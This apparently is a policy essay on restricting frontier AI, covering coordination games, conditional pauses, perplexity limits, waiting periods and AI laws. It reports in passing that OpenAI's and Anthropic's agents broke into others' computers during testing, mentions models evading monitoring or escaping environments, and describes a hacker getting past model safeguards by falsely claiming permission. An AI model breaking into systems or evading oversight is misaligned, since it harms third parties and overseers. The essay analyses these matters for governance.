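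None of the weaknesses that attackers used were new. The NCSC said that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and that the frameworks are noisy enough to detect fairly easily. This could mean that Mythos Preview's head start worked, because defenders fixed the flaws they found with it before attackers could exploit them. It could equally mean that defenders had prepared for the wrong problem, since many of the autumn's victims had left old, known weaknesses open. Both explanations may be partly right.

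Restricted models also contributed to the harm. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both closed models with safeguards. He was so careless that he edited his own résumé on the computer he was attacking from. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security, and they flagged a total of ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Honest security testers make the same requests, so attackers are hard to identify from the text alone.

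Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Less than five months later, such a model was free to download, although at roughly 3 trillion parameters it is too large for an ordinary desktop. He was right that such models would become more widely available, but the restriction was still useful if defenders made good use of the months before November.

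### Whether harm followed the number of unrestricted systems

The table compares the cases. "Wait" is the time between the first restricted system and a comparable system that people could use without those restrictions.

| Case | Restriction | Wait | Harm that followed | Use of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI withheld the full model | 6 months | Little evidence of misuse | Research on misuse, a text detector |
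| Image generators, 2022 | OpenAI filtered DALL-E 2 and limited access; Google kept Imagen private | 4½ months | Illegal images of children, among other abuse | OpenAI improved its own filters |
| Sexualized images, 2025–26 | OpenAI, Google and Meta refused most requests | None | Grok made 1.8 to 3 million images in under two weeks | No delay to use |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic sold access only to vetted organizations | Almost 7 months; under 1 month for a guarded rival | Attacks rose before an open-weight equivalent existed | Finding and repairing software flaws |
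| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026 | Moonshot removed hacking material from training | No stronger open-weight hacker known by early December | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |

Sexualized images and hacking have not been pure weakest-link problems, in which the first unrestricted system does nearly all the damage and later ones add little. The first open-weight image generator came out in 2022, but the largest known flood of sexualized images came from Grok more than three years later. Capable open-weight models were available well before September, but hacking attacks rose when criminals also had good frameworks for running the models.

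A simple count of unrestricted systems does no better. Grok was one of many image generators, yet it produced more than its five leading competitors combined. It stood out for its enormous audience and how little effort it required. In terms of the earlier formulas, the developers were of very unequal size, and restricting the largest one achieved far more than restricting several obscure websites would have.

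One unrestricted system matters more for people determined to do harm. The offenders on the dark-web forum were willing to install software and learn to use it, so one open-weight model was enough for them, regardless of what OpenAI and Google refused to do. Most casual users of X won't go to that trouble. Restrictions by the most popular companies therefore prevent a lot of casual abuse but much less of the serious kind.

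Experience with ordinary criminal software also shows that users who want to do harm move to whatever is still available, though each move takes some effort. Uren describes how, after the police shut down several programs for stealing passwords and other data, many criminals moved to one called Rhadamanthys. The police shut that down too, in November 2025. Its customers could find newer alternatives, but they had to spend time and effort adapting to them.

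This weakens the case for relying on partial adoption to prevent the worst misuse, because someone planning a biological attack would be more like the offenders on the forum than the users of X.

### How far the lessons carry

All of these harms left people able to respond. Companies can restore hacked computers from backups, and xAI changed Grok's rules within weeks of the scandal. The victims of sexualized images may never get every copy removed, but society kept working and could decide what to do next. If a system permanently disempowered humanity, nobody would be able to tighten the rules afterwards.

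People also misused these systems on purpose, or at least asked for the output they got, and none of the systems seized power for itself. Grok did more harm with a large audience because each user added some images, but a misaligned system might do harm without an audience if it had enough ability and access to computers. The finding that popularity matters more than the number of systems may therefore not apply to misaligned power-seeking, where a single deployment inside a little-known laboratory could be dangerous.

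It is difficult to separate the causes even of the harms that did occur. Attacks rose in autumn 2026 as models got cheaper and frameworks improved. The most useful comparison would be with a 2026 in which Mythos Preview went on public sale in April, because it would show how many attacks the restriction prevented, but nobody can rerun the year. The restriction might have prevented a great many attacks, since most companies had not yet started rushing to make repairs, or few, if criminals were doing well enough with older models.

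Successful restrictions are especially easy to overlook. Google's original Imagen caused no scandal because hardly anyone outside the company could use it, and Leahy's unpublished copy of GPT-2 is now little remembered. A developer may also drop a project that looks too dangerous and never mention it. In most of the known cases, somebody else released a similar system, so these cases probably make restriction look less effective than it has been.

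## When developers would agree to restrict together

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down in 2026 without an agreement. Whether an agreement would last depends mainly on what a developer would do if it knew its rivals were holding back. Someone would have to stop a developer that would race ahead, but one that would rather hold back too only needs good reason to believe the others will.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

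Game theorists have a standard model for each case. In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by testifying against the other, whatever the other does, so both testify and get longer sentences than if both had kept quiet. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter goes after the stag if he expects his partner to do the same, and otherwise settles for a hare.

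In his 2026 essay on restraint, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argues that people too readily assume AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma. He imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. One country puts the chance of human extinction at 50 percent if it alone rushes and 60 percent if only its rival does, because it thinks it would build more safely. It puts the chance at 10 percent if neither rushes. The figures are illustrative, and the same reasoning applies to two companies.

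The best choice also depends on how much each side minds losing. Let a side value its own victory at 1, extinction at 0 and its rival's victory at *v*. If neither rushes, the outcome is a compromise worth (1 + *v*)/2. When the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2. Holding back is better if

0.9(1 + *v*)/2 > 0.5

which is true when *v* is above about 0.11. A side that considers its rival's victory as bad as extinction will rush even if the rival holds back. But a side that values the rival's victory at even an eighth of its own will hold back as long as the rival does.

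If the rival rushes, holding back is worth only 0.4*v*. Carlsmith gives no figure for the case in which both rush. If we assume that only the first finished system matters and that each side is equally likely to build it, rushing is worth 0.25 + 0.2*v*. This is more than 0.4*v* for any *v* up to 1, so a side should rush if its rival does. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *v* is below 0.11 and a stag hunt when it is above. The last column of the table shows how confident a side must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same.

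| Value of rival's victory (*v*) | Both hold back | Rush alone | Hold back alone | Both rush | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | Never enough |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 16% |

Both sides use these numbers because each thinks it is the safer one, and they can't both be right. Correcting the mistake changes little. If both put the risk at 50 percent no matter who rushes, the confidence needed at *v* = 0.5 falls only from 46 to 42 percent. How bad each side thinks losing would be matters much more.

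Carlsmith notes that restraint can also be the best choice even when the rival rushes, if the two sides' alignment failures are partly independent, so that a second rushed system adds to the danger. If both systems are built and their risks of failure are independent, humanity's chance of survival is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. At *v* = 0.5, joining the race is then worth 0.15, less than the 0.20 from staying out.

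In a stag hunt, pessimism can be self-fulfilling. A government that announces that its rival will certainly cheat gives the rival a reason to cheat. Carlsmith concludes that showing willingness to cooperate has some value even before anyone can enforce an agreement. He does not claim that, without enforcement, the incentives favor slowing down.

The more developers there are, the more each must trust the others before agreeing to hold back. Suppose each developer decides independently, and a single one that rushes ahead is enough to undo the benefit of the others' restraint. At *v* = 0.5, a developer with two rivals will hold back only if it thinks each of them is about 68 percent likely to do the same. With nine rivals, that figure rises to about 92 percent. An agreement among the three leaders therefore needs much less trust than one among all ten capable developers, if the three can ignore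 the other seven for a while.

### A player who denies the danger

Carlsmith's game changes if one player thinks there is no extinction risk, because that player will rush whatever its rival does. With *v* = 0.5, it values rushing alone at 1 and mutual restraint at 0.75, so it rushes when its rival holds back. It also rushes when its rival rushes, because an even chance of winning is better than losing. It values a race at 0.75 too, so it gains nothing from an agreement to restrain, and it prefers the race if slowing down costs any money.

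This is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would like a binding agreement. Here the rival is content to race, so only the cautious player wants one. Being trustworthy doesn't solve the cautious player's problem. It knows its rival will rush, so it compares 0.20 for holding back with 0.35 for racing, and it races too.

A developer can behave this way without denying the danger. If mutual restraint cuts the risk to a fifth, as Carlsmith assumes, then at *v* = 0.5 a developer should match its rival's restraint only if it thinks rushing while the rival holds back carries at least a 29 percent chance of extinction. Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes very badly and Musk's of a 20 percent chance of annihilation are both below that threshold. The comparison is loose, since neither man was describing a company that rushes while the rest hold back.

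At *v* = 0.9 the necessary risk is only 6 percent. Companies in the same country might be close to that case if their leaders care more about surviving than about which of them wins, but rival governments probably are not.

### Promises that depend on what others do

A developer that fears holding back alone can promise to hold back if others do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes several such promises in an appendix, which the company added when it gave up its unconditional commitment to pause. The two most important cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

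Anthropic promises that if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety measures, and delay if necessary, when it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with highly capable models can make strong safety arguments. A weaker promise applies when a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost: Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

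The second promise applies only if all competitors have a good safety argument, so a single competitor without one releases Anthropic from it. The company says it would still strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. It also admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether a condition applies and will have to use its judgment.

Conditional promises can also leave everyone waiting. If two developers each promise to act once the other has acted, both can keep their word forever by doing nothing. They need a common signal to act at the same time.

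### Pausing together when a test finds danger

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities and treat a failure as a signal to pause together. The failed model's developer would stop training and deploying it and tell the other developers, who would stop work on similar models. All of them would also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. They would resume after investigating the failure and meeting a safety standard, which might be stricter than the one the model failed.

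A developer that finds a danger and stops alone falls behind rivals that never looked for one. It loses much less if those rivals must stop too, so a shared pause makes it easier to be honest about the danger. But the developer may still prefer not to find the danger, and it can choose tests that are unlikely to reveal it.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, hire the same auditor, or follow a law. They find the shared auditor particularly promising. It would run the same tests on every developer's models, warn the other developers when a model failed, and decide when work could resume. With a separate auditor for each developer, a company that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

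OpenAI's Astra shows how the scheme might have worked. Once OpenAI had judged the model's hacking abilities critical, Google, Anthropic and the others would have had to stop work on similar models at once. They would also have had to agree on which models counted as similar. Alaga and Schuett leave open both that question and the level of danger that should trigger a pause. Anthropic's ambiguous biology tests suggest that choosing that level would be difficult.

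Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that under voluntary pausing, a single developer that doesn't take part might cause severe harm. A contract would bind developers more firmly, but signatories could still pay the penalty and continue development. Open-weight models also can't be recalled once released, so members would have to stop publishing the weights of frontier systems. To join, Moonshot and several other Chinese developers would have to change how they release models.

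### Starting only when enough have joined

Treaties often address the fear of acting first with a minimum-participation clause, which delays the obligations until enough parties have joined. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, could take effect only after at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption had ratified it. A country could therefore ratify without the risk of cutting its use of these chemicals almost alone.

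Such a clause helps most in a stag hunt, where everyone wants to join if enough others do. The protocol went further by restricting trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Barrett, the economist who studied smallpox eradication, argues that outsiders lost more trade as more countries joined, until staying out cost more than joining. Every country eventually ratified the treaty. Money for poorer countries and the development of substitute chemicals also helped.

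An AI agreement could count compute the way the protocol counted consumption, so that seven trailing developers couldn't bring it into force without the leaders. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 cover five American developers. If the agreement needed members with two-thirds of their combined compute to take effect, it could start without OpenAI, since the other four had 72 percent. If it needed three-quarters, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could each block it. The estimates are too rough to rely on when the margins are this small, and developers would have an incentive to dispute them.

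The trade restrictions would be harder to copy. A developer that stays out might lose access to rented chips or to its rivals' models, but only if the companies that sell them cooperate. Chemical firms could also earn money from substitutes, whereas a developer that agrees not to build a stronger system has no obvious replacement to sell. The minimum-participation clause removes the danger of acting alone, but without something like the trade restrictions, it gives a developer that denies the risk no reason to join.

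### The antitrust problem

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. A promise by three companies not to release better models for six months could look like a cartel, even if they made it for safety. Alaga and Schuett report this concern under both American and European law. They expect fewer difficulties if each developer makes its own agreement with a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They are not antitrust lawyers, and they recommend that developers get a formal legal opinion. They note that governments have granted exemptions to other industries on matters of public importance.

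AI companies have asked for an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and argue that suitably structured safety talks can go ahead in the meantime. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown agreed among the leading companies could also protect those companies' market shares. An agreement would be easier to defend if it covered only dangerous capabilities, left prices and customers alone, and gave the decisions to an independent auditor. However, a narrower agreement would also leave more AI development unrestricted.

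### What the companies' employees asked for

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement about the automation of AI research. It launched with 1,134 signatures, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later had 1,171. The signatories warned that AI capabilities might grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

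The statement asks for the means to carry out a pause, not for a pause itself, so it names no level of capability at which to slow down and no penalty for refusing. But it does address the trust problem. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that it helps to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. In a stag hunt, a developer needs to know that the others would also prefer restraint. More than a thousand signatures are some evidence of that, though weaker evidence about the executives who make the decisions. Still, the signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, who holds the equivalent post at Anthropic. Four months later, both were publicly discussing what a shared limit should measure.

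### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Suppose the model gives the word that actually comes next a probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>. Over *N* words,

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, and perplexity = *e*<sup>loss</sup>

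A model that always gives the right word a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4, so it is as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely words. Lower is better. (In practice, models predict tokens, which are often only parts of words.)

Pachocki's case for using perplexity as a measure is that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a vast amount of text. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that OpenAI's published scores are roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for its latest models. These must be on the logarithmic scale, since perplexity itself can't fall below 1. Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross common limits, set by perplexity and other measurements, until they are much better at understanding and monitoring their models. They would also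 agree on shared tests and ways to check one another's safety claims.

On November 30, Altman and Brockman said OpenAI supported limits on how much smarter than people AI can get. They proposed loosening the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They argued that without shared rules, cautious companies fall behind. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

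A limit on perplexity has one large advantage over a limit on computation, which is that it applies to the result of pretraining, however efficiently the developer got there. A fixed compute limit permits stronger and stronger models as algorithms improve. In a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and to build limits around.

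But nobody knows which score is dangerous. Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because their models divide text into pieces differently and learn from different data. Pachocki acknowledged this difficulty, and also that the lower limit scores might approach is unknown.

### Anthropic's reply

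In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own scores on December 4 and offered to work on shared measures. He considers perplexity an excellent research tool but, on its own, a poor basis for a limit.

His main objection is that a perplexity limit ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from feedback. The Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports his figures in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

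OpenAI's graph supports him. Mowshowitz notes that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. The same limit would restrict more now, because pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3.

Developers could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Suppose one word in 300 contains a Z, and a model assigns such words a probability of one in a billion instead of one in ten. Its perplexity rises by about 6 percent, but the model is hardly any less useful. Kaplan likewise argues that developers could worsen their scores at almost no cost without weakening their models.

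His third worry is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of environments where its models practice, and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to recent incidents. In describing Anthropic's reply, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the delay to find better training methods.

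These objections count against using perplexity alone, which Pachocki didn't propose. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be good as part of a larger system, but not as good as other ways of slowing progress. More measures would make a limit harder to cheat but would give negotiators more to disagree about.

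### Thresholds, checks and penalties

An agreement needs a limit, a way to find out who has crossed it and a reason not to cross it. The proposals differ in how much of this they specify.

| Proposal | Where the limit is | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conditional promises | Models that could replace its researchers or double the pace of progress | Mostly Anthropic | None; the policy is voluntary |
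| Coordinated pausing with a shared auditor | A failed set of tests, with the pass mark undecided | The auditor | Depends on the contracts |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | None | Tools still to be developed | None |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Perplexity and other measures, with no first level | Developers check one another's claims; no overall inspector | None named |
| Kaplan's reply | Adds three measures to perplexity | Open | Open |

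American companies already have one joint commitment, a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six of them signed with President Trump in late September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Altman has suggested that discussing perplexity could help the companies keep their promise under the accord to develop safety standards.

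The earlier game gives a rough idea of how large penalties would need to be. A cautious developer that considers losing as bad as extinction gains only 0.05 by breaking an agreement its rival keeps (0.50 instead of 0.45). If inspectors catch half of all violations, a penalty equal to a tenth of the value of victory is enough to deter it. A developer that sees no danger and values its rival's victory at 0.5 gains 0.25, so the penalty has to equal half the value of victory. Penalties just large enough to deter the developers who want an agreement would therefore be far too small to deter the one most likely to break it.

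Inspectors would also have to catch violations during training, because if a developer gains decisive power by breaking the agreement, nobody may be able to punish it afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company plans to let in outside evaluators, who would monitor figures such as how much AI research is done by AI systems themselves and how the company divides its compute. That would allow early checks at Anthropic, but an agreement would need similar monitoring at every other developer.

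## What national and regional laws can cover

The developer most likely to race ahead has the least reason to sign a voluntary agreement, but a law binds every developer within a government's reach, including one whose leaders think the danger is imaginary. A law also removes the fear of holding back alone, because rivals in the same country must stop at the same time. And companies that slow down because a law tells them to can't be accused of running a cartel.

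Carlsmith is more hopeful about law within one country than about restraint between countries, though still fairly pessimistic about both. A basic job of a state is to solve coordination problems that private actors won't solve themselves, and states already have regulators and courts for this. No equivalent body exists for the whole world, and Carlsmith doesn't think creating one is clearly a good idea, since a world government with a monopoly on force would bring its own dangers.

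He thinks domestic law should require any company that takes a meaningful risk of killing everyone to present a safety case, a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe. He wants safety cases to be at least as thorough as those for nuclear power and commercial flight, and he thinks it should be illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that the system meets clear standards.

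Six of the ten or so developers able to build frontier systems are American and four are Chinese, so an American law could cover six, including all three leaders. Restricting those six would cut the total risk from 65 to 34 percent if each unrestricted developer posed an independent 10 percent risk, but only from 99.9 to 94 percent if each posed a 50 percent risk. Two national laws, one American and one Chinese, could in principle cover all ten. China already requires companies to register generative AI services before offering them to the public, but those rules mainly control content and exempt systems that the Chinese public can't use.

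### What the existing laws require

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission power over frontier models. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The strictest rules apply to models above the Act's compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold for these rules, based partly on how many businesses use it.

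Developers of these models must test them for dangerous behavior, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice explains how to meet these requirements, according to the European Commission (2026). The Commission's AI Office can demand information and access to a model. Its staff is small for the task, with 40 of its 140 members working on AI safety, as Agence Europe reported. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office, though, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

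The EU AI Act mainly regulates how a developer handles risk and does not cap capabilities. But the European Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the developer withdraw it, so the Act can also restrict deployment. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is mostly a disclosure law. It covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents to the state, and send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law doesn't require developers to get approval before training or releasing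 a model.

SB 53 turns a voluntary promise into a legal one, because California's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework. The developer can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. SB 53 would therefore allow a change like Anthropic's decision to drop its unconditional commitment to pause.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The version legislators first passed would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

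| Law or proposal | Scope | Main requirements | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or designated by the Commission, on the EU market | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | The Commission, within the EU |
| SB 53 | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties only for developers with large revenues | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents | Nobody |
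| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Nobody |
| Amodei's proposal | Companies at or near the frontier | Assess risks, accept tests and outside evaluators, wait before using new models for AI research | A government agency, even during training |

The state penalties are tiny by industry standards. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York can fine a repeat offender $3 million. The European maximum is 3 percent of annual sales, or about 11 days' worth. That would hurt a company, but it probably wouldn't deter one that expects to win the race to superintelligence. Losing the right to sell in Europe would cost such a company much more.

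### What Amodei wants Congress to pass

The United States has no comparable federal law. President Trump has issued an executive order on AI, but in June Amodei said it should go further and require tests for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

In his November 30 essay, Amodei outlined a five-part federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. First, developers would have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Second, government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test the models. Third, independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Fourth, a new model could not help build its successors until a waiting period had passed.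 Fifth, developers could not train or deploy models whose safeguards were no longer adequate for their capabilities.

Two of these parts would let a government agency halt the training of a model that nobody outside the company had used. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the AI industry, covers the waiting period and, in its second part, compares the power to block training to a license to train. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. Carlsmith would go further in one respect by making it illegal to proceed without a certificate.

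The agency would have to rely on the same kind of ambiguous tests that caused problems for Anthropic's own policy. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, expects disputed judgments under any process because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still supports the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

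Amodei and Lifland disagree about what to limit. In September Amodei suggested capping the compute that companies use for capabilities research, but he now prefers capability thresholds because they reward developers for making their models safer. Lifland prefers the cap. An inspector can measure compute without judging how dangerous a model is, a judgment that a threshold requires each time. But a cap slows careful and careless developers equally.

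Any federal law would also have to settle what happens to state laws. Amodei wants it to set minimum standards and let states be stricter in most areas. Anthropic's lobbying has been less consistent. According to 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI"踩刹车"？* (2026), Amodei conceded on December 7, after the text of a federal proposal by the company had leaked, that its terms for overriding state law were too broad and that the company should not have made it look like a complete bill.

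He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they have complied with the rules. Liability can encourage companies to be careful about harm they can afford to pay for. It is much less useful against a catastrophe, because the damage might exceed everything the company owns, or there might be no court left to award compensation. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

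Whether such a law will pass is uncertain. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. But a bill would ordinarily need President Trump's signature, and he has signed an order to curtail state AI laws. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

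### How much a waiting period would slow development

The waiting period in Amodei's proposal is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. A company that trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for 60 to 90 days at first. A qualified agency could later make the wait much longer.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, explains how a similar rule could work. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the model's exact weights. This would fix the date and identify the model without revealing it. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to counter a harmful model that was already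 causing damage.

A company might avoid the rule by improving its models in steps too small to trigger it. The proposal therefore compares each new model with the last one that completed a wait, so small improvements add up until the rule applies. The proposal would let developers keep training during the wait. Banning training would give them a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and better training methods would accumulate unused until the wait ended.

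Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied the rule to the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The expected delay to superintelligence is longer than 60 days because every new generation has to wait, but it is still modest because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days if the company kept it up.

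Lifland, using the same project's modeling, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates are very uncertain, and their agreement is weak evidence because they share a model. He also estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research continues. He thinks this figure is slightly too low, but it suggests that a short wait before using new models would slow progress more than a longer delay to a single training run.

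Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. If Chinese developers, who learn from American models, didn't slow down as well, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would also use up about 30 to 80 percent of an American lead of 6 to 12 months over China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead, and so would probably require Chinese cooperation.

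### Research and internal use

Laws that apply when a product goes on sale can miss the most dangerous stage. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents during testing are the first serious test of the AI Act.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. 虎嗅网's *当"未发布AI模型"进入法律视野* (2026) explains that this may free an unreleased model from the duties to test for risk, report incidents and maintain security. The article also reports that OpenAI's team noticed abnormal communications during testing in May and let training continue. A duty that began only when the model went on the market would have come too late to affect that decision.

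The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the office asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

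By December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Other legal experts doubt that the Act reaches that far.

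Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies can't assume a model is exempt just because they keep it in-house. The Act's preamble partly supports this. It exempts purely internal use only if the use isn't essential to a product for others and doesn't affect people's rights, and an agent that breaks into somebody else's computers could well affect their rights. But Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that although OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, companies may not have to report future ones.

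American state laws go a little further. SB 53 applies once training starts, and its reports cover internal use. However, it defines critical incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurt nobody might meet neither test. An Illinois act also lists development as a trigger, according to 虎嗅网, but the main disclosures in these state laws are still due at deployment. Amodei's proposal would close more of the gap because it requires a risk assessment when training begins.

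### Developers outside the rules

A compute threshold is easy to apply, but developers can easily stay under it, as DeepSeek and Moonshot have done with the EU's. SB 53 counts the computation used in later training as well as the original run, so a developer can't avoid its threshold by splitting training into stages. A developer can still stay under it by using more efficient training methods or by training a small model on the outputs of a large one.

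The gap grows as algorithms improve. A developer could soon match a model that was just above SB 53's compute threshold while using less compute than the threshold. The number of models above any fixed threshold is also growing, so the same rule can cover more and more ordinary models while missing some dangerous ones. Lawmakers could lower the threshold repeatedly, but then they would regulate many more companies. Revenue thresholds can miss a start-up that raises billions of dollars and builds a dangerous system before selling anything, which would let it avoid most of SB 53's duties.

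Open-weight models from abroad are even harder to regulate. The AI Act's partial exemption for open-source models does not extend to those with systemic risk, so Moonshot has obligations if it offers such a model in Europe. The Commission can order it to stop offering the model, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and copies on foreign servers are hard to block. A fine has little effect on a company with no European sales or property. Restricting open weights would also meet resistance at home. Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*, reports that more than 30 companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter in July warning that such restrictions would leave AI capability in too few hands.

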